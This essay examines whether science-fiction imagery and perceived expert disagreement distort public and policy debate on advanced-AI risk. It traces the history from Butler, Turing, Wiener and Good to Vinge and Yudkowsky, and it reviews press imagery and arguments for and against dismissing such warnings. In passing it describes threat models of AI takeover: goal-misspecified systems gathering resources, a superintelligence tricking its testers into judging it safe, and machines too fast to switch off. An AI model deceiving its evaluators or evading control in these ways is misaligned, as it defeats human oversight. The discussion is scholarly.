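# How science fiction and expert disagreement affect public debate about policy on advanced AI

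## What is the claim that science fiction keeps AI policy from being debated seriously?

Researchers who warn that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity have complained for years that people dismiss the warnings because they sound like science fiction films. They often add that apparent disagreement among computer scientists about whether there is anything to worry about gives everyone else an excuse to wait. If they are right, governments may be neglecting a serious question for a poor reason. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers from the Sapience Project, a London think-tank, makes both complaints. The "singularity" is a supposed turning-point, which some writers expect around 2045, when machines or enhanced humans become so much more intelligent than people today that nobody can foresee what follows.

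Eden's main charge is that critics attack film plots instead of the published arguments. In *The Terminator* an AI called Skynet sends robots to kill people, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden wrote that nearly all careful writers on the singularity reject this "robot uprising" as fantasy, yet critics keep refuting it, and some have attributed it to authors who had taken pains to disown it. He cited articles in the Guardian and the technology magazine Ars Technica. He thought these attacks muddle the argument, make the debate itself look illegitimate, and give the impression, which he called largely inaccurate, that experts disagree about whether the subject matters at all. He feared a "policy vacuum" in which the concerns turn out to have some truth and no government has prepared.

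Examples of the habit are easy to find. In *AI Robopocalypse*, a commentator for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think-tank, discussed a planned film about a murderous AI and said that machines are no more likely than vampires to threaten real people. But plenty of critics and sceptics do better. A writer in Skeptic, a magazine devoted to debunking, told readers to forget the Hollywood version and then explained the worry about an amoral system that destroys people inadvertently. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a case against building policy around superintelligence on the grounds that the assumptions are uncertain and technically disputed, without relying on a comparison to film. Eden's two articles show that the confusion happens but not how common it is, because he did not count how often critics do one or the other.

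Eden's statement about the experts is weaker still, because he offered no survey. He reported that nobody in the conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010 argued for ignoring AI risks, but people who bring papers to a session on the singularity are hardly a representative sample of computer scientists. The book that came out of those sessions gave a whole part to critics, several of whom regarded the singularity as a religious idea. Besides fiction, Eden blamed the confusion on other things, including the word "singularity", which covers both superintelligent machines and biologically enhanced people. He didn't object to fiction itself, and thought *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* depicted machines more rationally than the blockbusters did.

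Others had made the complaint before him. In *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), an editorial in Science, the astronomer Martin Rees suggested that after so many "end of the world" productions it may be hard to persuade the public that real catastrophes could arise. In *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article in The Independent, the physicist and three other scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They opened the article with the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, so some of the association with science fiction comes from the people giving the warnings. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed this association, along with false alarms and party politics, among the things that could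 spoil discussion of the subject. Like Rees, they described a problem that might arise.

### The terms and the argument in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people at nearly all of them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though some authors use the term more narrowly. Critch and Krueger, for instance, use it only for extinction, partly to avoid arguing about which other futures would be bad enough to count.

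Eden wanted critics to address an argument that doesn't assume the machine is malicious. Designers give a system a goal that leaves out something people care about, because nobody knows how to write all of that down. The omission is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable one gathers the resources it needs for its goal and treats people as irrelevant or in the way unless the goal gives it a reason to spare them. Eden borrowed his example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a well-meaning team whose superintelligence has the top goal of making paperclips and starts converting first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared humanity to the ants on a building site, which construction workers kill in large numbers without malice, and added that a superintelligence wouldn't need a Terminator-like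 body because it could act through laboratory equipment, satellites or the global economy.

### The four links

Eden did not set his complaint out in steps, but it amounts to a chain with four links:

1. Fiction supplies the public's picture of AI.
2. That picture, together with visible disagreement among experts, makes warnings look fanciful.
3. People and officials therefore disregard the warnings.
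4. Policy on advanced AI goes undebated.

Any one of these could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

The easiest part of the claim to believe is that fiction shapes how people picture AI. In 2023 a British television presenter told a researcher who had just warned of an existential threat that, having no experience of the subject, he thought of the Terminator, Skynet and films he had seen (BBC, *AI threats*). Nick Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, called the Terminator an "especially persistent foe" of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and has had to contend with the robot in press coverage of its work. Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, explained the influence of fiction by the availability heuristic: people judge a new problem by the examples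 that come to mind most easily, and because history has few examples of technology ending the world, experts and citizens alike turn to stories. This evidence makes it likely that films come to mind when people think about AI, but it does not establish that films are the main source of their beliefs. Surveys in which people name films as a source of their ideas would help to confirm the link, and experiments in which a randomly chosen group watches a film and comes away with a changed picture of AI would help more. The link would fail if people's ideas depended on their own use of AI, or on the news, regardless of what they had watched. Films are certainly not the only influence, since *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) lists personal experience and the wider social setting alongside the media as influences on how people see AI.

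It is much less obvious that the picture makes warnings look fanciful. Refusing to consider a warning because it resembles fiction may be called the science-fiction dismissal. An experimenter could test for it by giving two groups the same warning, mentioning the Terminator to only one, and asking both how plausible the warning seems. Expert disagreement needs a separate test, in which the groups read different accounts of how many experts share the concern. If the disagreement made a difference and the film did not, only the half of Eden's complaint about disagreement would hold. There is also reason to expect the film to make warnings more believable. Drezner cites research suggesting that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. If so, a familiar story could make a disaster easier to imagine and therefore easier to believe.

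Opinion polls are the natural evidence for whether the public disregards concerns about advanced AI, and if most people expressed concern, that would count heavily against a link between science fiction and disregard. But officials could be dismissive even if the public were worried, and evidence of their reasons has to come from hearings, speeches and government papers. The public may also not be the most important audience. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum gave a rough ranking of important audiences, with developers first, the institutions that fund or regulate them second, and the lay public last, because most of the research took place in private companies.

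Counting inquiries, bills and hearings can test the last link, an absence of policy debate, but a low count wouldn't show that fiction was the cause. Hawking and his co-authors complained in 2014 that little serious research went on outside a few non-profit institutes, and a legislature's record from that period might look just as thin. Officials may have had more pressing business, thought the technology was decades away, or listened to companies that wanted no rules. To confirm that fiction was the cause, someone would have to find officials who declined to take up the subject and said they did so because it resembled films, or at least find that interest rose when the association weakened. A busy debate while Terminator jokes were still common would be strong evidence against the claim.

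### The rival claim

Other writers agree with Eden that fiction dominates the public's picture of AI but draw the opposite conclusion. They think it frightens people and that this fear leads to bad laws. The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes the fullest case in the Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022). He argues that decades of dystopian films and television have prepared the ground for precautionary regulation, which treats an innovation as harmful until its makers prove it safe, and he thinks the European Union has already taken this approach. He expects such regulation to slow progress in medicine, transport and many other areas, and to lead talented people to leave the field. As a precedent, he cites the scientist J. Storrs Hall's claim that careers in nuclear physics collapsed after public attitudes turned against it about fifty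 years ago. Thierer also says the films draw attention away from duller problems, such as the safety of drones and the accuracy of medical algorithms.

He lists many gloomy films and quotes many people who dislike their influence but, like Eden, he doesn't measure what audiences believe after watching them. He also relied on the claim that the vast majority of experts saw no possibility of human-equivalent machines any time soon, and progress since 2022 has made that claim unreliable.

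Many policy writers argue that science fiction keeps AI policy from being debated seriously. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces the idea that uncontrolled science endangers humanity back to 1945. In its account, nuclear weapons really could destroy civilisation, and the films that followed them, from *On the Beach* to *Godzilla*, entrenched the idea. A writer in City Journal warned against regulating AI "as if science fiction were science fact". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes a related but more academic approach, applying to AI the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared and publicly performed visions of the future that institutions help to sustain. It finds that "doomsday" predictions shape funding and policy priorities in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned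 with AI risk.

Eden's and Thierer's claims about the public cannot both be true of the same people at the same time. If Eden is right, polls should find that most people are unworried, people who get their ideas about AI from films should be the least likely to believe a warning, and reminding people of the Terminator should lower support for regulation. If Thierer is right, polls should find widespread fear, people who watch many such films should be the most afraid, and the same reminder should raise support.

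Eden complained that an American think-tank had called Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". This was evidently the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which was on Thierer's side. ITIF nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award (ITIF 2015) and announced that they had won with 27 per cent of a public vote (ITIF 2016). Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite, but objected that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" spook policymakers and the public and so erode support for research. Someone may therefore call a warning science fiction because they expect others to believe it, and the insult is not evidence that the public shares their opinion.

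Fear and shallow debate can also go together. In New America's *Dystopian Sci-Fi and the Fear of Today and Tomorrow's Technology*, an editor gave the example of *Minority Report*, a film about arresting people for crimes they have yet to commit. The editor thought that if someone used the film to start a conversation about police forecasting software, people might go away thinking the software was creepy without ever asking how it works. If the public reacted that way, Thierer would be right about its attitudes and Eden would be right about the quality of the discussion.

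### Framing, salience and perceived consensus

In the study of public opinion, framing means presenting an issue in a way that makes some aspects stand out and suggests a judgement. "Luddite" is a frame, and so is a photograph of a Terminator above a news story, though the photograph may suggest "silly" to one reader and "deadly" to another. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a reply to the award in ACM Ubiquity, objected to the label because the honest way to answer a distorted worry is to point out the error in it. Frames can also affect politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can, under some conditions, create coalitions and policy demands.

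Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, which is separate from what they believe about it. Someone may think that AI could cause a catastrophe and still vote based on rents and hospitals. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, existential risk is not a prominent concern for most people, who worry more about concrete matters such as losing their jobs. People may rank the risk low because they dismiss it as science fiction, or they may fully believe in it and still worry more about other things. A poll that asks only for people's chief worry cannot distinguish between these explanations.

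Perceived scientific consensus is how much people think experts agree, whether or not they do. Eden's complaint about a false impression of discord is a claim about this perception, so testing it requires measuring both how much experts agree and how much the public thinks they agree. Whether experts agree may also depend on the question. Baum describes a dispute between Bostrom, who fears that a superintelligence could trick its testers into thinking it safe, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects testers to catch a dangerous system before it is clever enough to deceive them. Both take superintelligence seriously, but a newspaper could still truthfully report that experts disagree.

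## Why are warnings about machine intelligence associated with science fiction?

Warnings about machine intelligence developed alongside fiction on the subject. Novelists and scientists have borrowed ideas from each other since the 1860s, and the scientists have sometimes named the novel they had in mind, so people who notice that a warning about superintelligence resembles a story are often right. But the robot war that many of them picture comes much more from two films, *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), than from anything the researchers wrote.

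### Butler and Turing

The idea that machines might surpass people entered fiction through a newspaper letter, Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. Butler, a young English settler, applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants, and that people were steadily giving machines a power of self-regulation that would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He predicted that over the ages people would become the inferior race, and that man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

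Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He thought people would probably be better off than in their present wild state. Yet near the end of the letter he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it only proved that people were already slaves. It is hard to know how much of this he meant, because he also regretted that courtship between steam engines still seemed remote.

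Butler later built a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), on the article. *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a reader's letter in the same newspaper, cites a 1901 preface in which Butler named the article as the first part of the novel. In the novel, a traveller finds a country whose people destroyed their advanced machines because they feared the machines would supplant them.

Nearly eighty years after the novel, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, brought the idea back to science in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he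 referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for what that might look like. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, lists the talk as an early statement that machine intelligence could lead quickly to machine takeover. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's remarks from that year, that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing used the novel as an illustration and gave his own reasons for the prediction, but anyone who wanted to call it a storybook idea could point to his reference to *Erewhon*.

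### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), also started from Butler. Wiener (1960) complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science, that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines and flatly contradicted Butler's prediction. He attributed this to a common belief about machines, not to fiction. People believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and concluded that they could always step in and change its course.

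Wiener's counter-example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It examined the record of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After ten to twenty hours of learning, it could beat the man who had programmed it. His second point was that a machine that works much faster than people may finish a task long before anyone understands what it is doing, and by then it is too late to switch it off.

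Wiener used stories about magic to explain what could go wrong. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when factory machinery kills his son. In these tales, magic grants exactly what the person asked for. Wiener thought a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner in the same way, and that a machine trained on war games might win on points but leave the nation destroyed. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. More than half a century later, Eden accused critics of ignoring a very similar argument about badly specified goals.

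People soon retold the warning without its detail. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about Wiener headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", although neither the broom nor the bottle factory is evil.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers machine had beaten, replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. To think otherwise, he said, is to believe in magic or to regard the human will as an illusion. Samuel had a point against Wiener's claim that machines can be original. But his argument about will did not answer Wiener's warning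 about genies, which were dangerous because they carried out instructions to the letter, as a machine without a will can also do.

Samuel held his position for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers he wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation (Samuel, 1981). Samuel compared the warning to magic, not to science fiction, but the effect was similar. Wiener had chosen the comparison to make his argument clear, and it became a reason to think the argument childish.

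Journalists were comparing fears about intelligent machines with science fiction by 1964, twenty years before *The Terminator*, so the film cannot have created the association. That year, the interviewer for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether it was science fiction to talk about thinking robots taking over the earth. Wiener answered that it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to the machine. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) placed the fear of computers in a tradition that included the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science-fiction magazines.

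### Good and HAL

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought scientists were the ones who had fallen behind. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recalled that around 1950 most scientists had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. At meetings they liked to repeat that a computer will do only what someone has programmed it to do, except when it goes wrong. Samuel had told Wiener nearly the same thing word for word, but Good thought the argument was becoming less convincing now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems. He guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978, and he wanted there to be only one, controlled by the United Nations.

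Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Many quotations of the passage leave out these two remarks, though flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*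 includes them.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the idea to Good's interest in artificial neural networks, computer models loosely based on brain cells, so Good had not simply copied it from a novel. In 1960 IBM asked Good to assess an early network, the Perceptron, and within two years he was giving the talks that became the 1965 paper. Barrat also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

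Stanley Kubrick then consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, suggests that his papers must have made him seem the obvious person to ask. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he travelled to Hollywood for this in 1967, while a Virginia Tech library blog says he advised Kubrick before moving to America that year. The blog's version is likelier, since Kubrick made the film in England. Nobody seems to have recorded what Good told him, and the blog only presumes that HAL owed much to Good. HAL does not illustrate Good's paper, because it never designs a better machine and there is no intelligence explosion.

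### Vinge and Joy

By the 1990s, the same person could be both a scientist warning about machine intelligence and a science-fiction writer. Vernor Vinge taught computer science at San Diego State University and wrote novels, and he had already used the singularity in his fiction when he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In support, he quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of a "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought, however, that von Neumann meant the acceleration of ordinary technical progress rather than the creation of a superior intellect. He also reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were finding that they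 could no longer see past a point in the fairly near future. Vinge's essay thus used novelists' difficulty with plots as part of a scientific argument, and it is hard to say whether the science influenced the fiction or the other way around.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He had grown up on Isaac Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek*, and he admitted that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He changed his mind after the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom he respected, gave him a technical argument that they might be a near-term possibility. Joy argued that researchers should give up some work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because its products might copy themselves out of control.

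### What *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* changed

In *The Terminator*, an American defence computer called Skynet decides that humanity is a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with armed machines, some of them built to look human. The survivors organise an army and are about to win, so Skynet sends a killer robot back in time to murder their leader's mother before he is born. In *The Matrix*, the machines have already won a war and keep people asleep in pods, but a band of rebels escapes and fights back with guns and kung fu.

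Both films make the machines hostile to people and give them bodies and armies. Very little of this appears in the literature from Butler to Good. Butler's machines are considerate masters, Turing's are just cleverer than people, and Wiener's do as they are told. Even HAL has no body apart from the ship and its cameras, commands no troops, and loses when one astronaut disconnects it by hand. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of superintelligence, later called the "robot rebellion" the stuff of science fiction and thought indifference a more likely danger than malice.

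The idea of a robot rebellion is older than the films. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer inside a mountain takes over the world without a robot army, by threatening to fire nuclear missiles, and is still in charge at the end. Robot soldiers may have become the standard villain because an adventure film needs an enemy that its heroes can see, shoot at and have some chance of beating.

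The most misleading part of the typical plot is probably the war that people can win. It suggests that everyone would know when the trouble had started and that courage and firepower would then help. Wiener worried that people would not realize until too late that they needed to switch anything off, and in Good's account there might be no contest at all after the first machine was built. Someone who has the film in mind can reasonably think that a robot army is a long way off and that there will be time to deal with it when it appears.

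### Why computer scientists kept away from the subject

Computer scientists might have corrected this picture, but for a long time most of them preferred not to discuss the subject. One reason is that their field has been through at least two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's science funding body that AI had fallen far short of the impact its practitioners had promised, and Britain stopped funding most of the work. American military funding shrank in the same decade. Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but fell again at the end of the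 decade when the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed.

People in the field foresaw the second AI winter. At a panel held by the main American AI society in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the big government programmes failed, start-up companies collapsed, and everybody hurriedly renamed their research projects. Much of this happened. In 2005, the New York Times reporter John Markoff wrote that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

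During the AI winters, warnings about superintelligence were awkward because they sounded like a science fiction film and implied that AI might succeed spectacularly, the kind of promise funders had stopped believing. A researcher who wanted a grant for speech recognition had nothing to gain from raising the subject. The stigma outlasted the winters. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled in 2015 that until a couple of years earlier, when he told people he was trying to build AGI, their first reaction was always that he was nuts.

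The winters cannot fully explain the reticence, because it began before them. Samuel rejected Wiener's warning in 1960, when the field was young and confident. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, quoted a local newspaper that asked who but a science-fiction writer would venture to predict the future of computers. In the 1964 interview, Wiener refused to describe what a computer with a gene-like memory might do, because it "would sound too much like science fiction". Many scientists also kept quiet because they thought such machines were impossible or centuries away, which was a reasonable opinion given the computers of the time. The winters probably made it riskier to disagree with them. A handful of recollections cannot show how many researchers worried privately but said nothing.

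When engineers mention fictional robots, they tend to choose friendly ones. Omar Mubin, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues searched engineering papers for 21 famous fictional robots and found 121 mentions. WALL-E, a friendly rubbish compactor, had 20, HAL had 15 and the Terminator had 2. About half the mentions were utopian and only 21 were dystopian. Mubin's team wondered whether engineers avoided the darker examples out of unease or just didn't know about them.

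### Do newspapers really illustrate AI with Terminators?

Campaigners and AI researchers often blame the press for continuing to depict AI as a robot. The non-profit group Better Images of AI points out that an internet search for "AI images" brings up humanoid robots, glowing brains, metal hands reaching out like Michelangelo's Adam, and Terminators. Critics say that such pictures mislead readers about what AI is and hide the people responsible for it. One critic compared illustrating an article on language models with a robot to illustrating an article on apples with a pear.

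*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, tests the complaint about AI pictures in the news. The researchers found only one reliable earlier count of what such pictures show, in a short conference paper. They collected 818 images from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle, published in six German national newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the twelve months after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Coders listed the objects in each picture. People made up 44 per cent of the objects in the first period and 45 per cent in the second, and they were usually the people the article was about. Robots fell from 16 per cent to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 per cent to 13 per cent.

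These are shares of all the objects shown, and one picture can show several. In the later period the coders found 67 robots in 668 pictures, so at least about nine in ten pictures had no robot. In 2019, by the same calculation, up to nearly a quarter of the pictures could have included one, which is enough to explain why people noticed them. Almost all the robots in the later period were humanoid, so the cliché survives, but it is a small part of the coverage. Robots illustrated only 8 per cent of the later articles on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists who had used ChatGPT may have come to think of AI as a computer program rather than a robot.

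Yeqing Kong's earlier conference paper, from 2019, found a similar pattern in other countries. People appeared in 72 per cent of the AI pictures in the New York Times and 85 per cent of those in China Daily, but pictures that tried to show the AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. The complaint and the counts may both be right, because newspapers mostly avoid the problem of drawing software by printing a photograph of a scientist or a manager, and use a robot when they have to depict the AI. By 2022, even when depicting the AI itself, the German titles were using computers more often than robots.

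The German study covers only serious newspapers and magazines, whereas the campaigners complain mostly about image searches and stock-photo libraries, where the Terminator may be as common as they say. Counting pictures also doesn't measure whether they change anyone's opinion, and readers may remember one picture of a metal skull longer than a dozen photographs of managers.

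## Is likeness to fiction a good reason to discount a warning?

A warning's likeness to fiction is a good reason to ask how someone arrived at it, but not to reject it. Stories can make an event seem more likely than it is, and several people who warned about machine intelligence read or wrote such stories. But whether machines could escape human control depends on facts about machines, and some relevant facts became known in 2026.

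### The case for the dismissal

A film gives people a vivid memory of something that has never happened, so the availability heuristic may make a robot war seem likelier to them than it should. Detail makes the problem worse. A detailed scenario can never be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, because every added detail also has to turn out right. If a plot has twenty independent details and each is 90 per cent likely, the whole plot has about a one in eight chance.

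People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it has more detail, although adding detail cannot make it more likely. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an experiment from the Cold War. One group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and gave higher figures. In a later experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and is one of the best-known people giving the warnings, so it is not only sceptics who cite this evidence.

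A thoughtful critic can build on these findings to argue that an outsider might be wise to distrust warnings that resemble fiction, even without being able to fault the arguments for them. Novelists choose plots because they are exciting. Researchers who grew up on the novels will tend to notice hypotheses that resemble the plots, and clever people can find arguments for almost any hypothesis they notice.

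The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar case in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it ten years later. Cegłowski called the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", but he thought too many people took it seriously for him to ignore it. He distinguished an inside view, which judges an argument on its merits, from an outside view, which judges it by the people who make it and the people they associate with. Suppose visitors in robes come to the door with an argument that a UFO is coming, and nobody can refute it. On the outside view, he said, they are still a cult. He thought belief in superintelligence had the marks of a religion, including an all-powerful being, a feeling of urgency and a need for money. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* makes a related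 comparison with millenarian prophecy, in which a corrupt world is warned and then goes through a time of trials.

Recent critics have put more weight on the idea's history in fiction. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, traced a line from Asimov's laws of robotics through HAL to William Gibson's novels. He wrote that Bostrom had "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse" by treating a science-fiction premise as an object of systematic study. He also objected that Yudkowsky and others preferred thought experiments to data and built an intricate theory of something that did not exist, though he conceded that their work had clarified questions about control that later proved useful. His larger complaint was that talk of superintelligence benefits the companies building AI and draws attention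 from present harms.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio thought the warnings had persuaded lawmakers and journalists because they confirm beliefs that people have absorbed from decades of science fiction, "from R.U.R. to Her". He drew on his own experience of policy meetings and gave no measurements. The journal article *Orga is not Mecha* goes further and argues that people in the AI industry worry about autonomous machines as a psychological defence, because they cannot face their responsibility for the damage their industry does to society and the environment.

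### Why origins do not settle the matter

These critics may be right about why people believe the warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Even if every researcher who fears superintelligence got the idea from science fiction, a machine's behaviour would not depend on what its critics or designers had read.

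If someone expects a machine takeover only because of a novel, that is a good reason to discount their warning. But Wiener argued from a checkers program that beat its programmer, and Good had been studying an early neural network. Fiction does not seem to have fixed anyone's conclusions either. According to Arc, Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 hoping to bring about the singularity, a term that a novelist had made popular, and only later decided that AI threatened humanity.

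Another weakness of the outside view is that its answer depends on the comparison chosen. Cegłowski compared people who worry about AI to a UFO cult. Yet he began his talk with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which must have sounded at least as outlandish as a robot uprising. The danger was that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. The physicists calculated the margin of safety and found it satisfactory. They were right to investigate the question even though it resembled pulp fiction.

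Cegłowski answered that the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has comparable laws for minds. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the time. This is a much better objection than likeness to fiction, but it can go out of date, since people can now run experiments on machines that did not exist in 2016.

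### Fictional evidence counts for neither side

Yudkowsky criticized "generalizing from fictional evidence", which means drawing conclusions about the real world from things that someone invented for a story. Both believers and dismissers of warnings about AI can make this mistake. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he wrote that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

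He thought people treated the plot of the *Terminator* films as something that had once happened in another country, and asked whether it would happen here. They didn't literally believe the films, since nobody who had seen them hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. An author can't write "I don't know" or give a character a sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. The author has to pick one future out of an enormous number, and usually picks it because it makes a good story.

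Yudkowsky expressed the size of this problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Suppose a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* starts as one of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities. Narrowing these to four would take 98 bits, and only then would it make sense to ask whether *The Matrix* was the right one. Someone who opens a discussion with that question has skipped nearly all the evidence needed to answer it. The number 100 is only an illustration, but the point holds for any large range of possible futures.

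An invented machine can't be evidence about real ones, so a person who fears AI because Skynet started a nuclear war is making a mistake, and so is a person who feels safe because Skynet is absurd. Yudkowsky admitted to making the same mistake. When somebody cited a character in a Vinge novel to argue that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character.

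The psychological findings also suggest that people may underestimate a danger. Yudkowsky pointed out that a detailed reassurance can be as misleading as a detailed threat. If people are safe only because of A, B, C, D and E, the failure of any one of them could be fatal. He also cited research showing that people on flood plains tend to prepare for floods as large as the ones they remember. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may underestimate the chance of one. Films do little to correct this. Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning would not be much fun to watch, although that outcome may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots.

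Advocates of AI safety can dismiss arguments as hastily as their opponents do. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suggested that sensational press coverage had given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that any mention of AI risk reminded them of Hollywood. This is plausible, but he cited no survey of researchers to support it. He then dismissed several of Cegłowski's arguments, including the ones about emus and Einstein's cat, on the grounds that their quality could be guessed from their names. This is much like dismissing a warning because it sounds like a film. Gray (2017), in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, instead replied to each argument in turn.

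### *The Terminator* and the published argument

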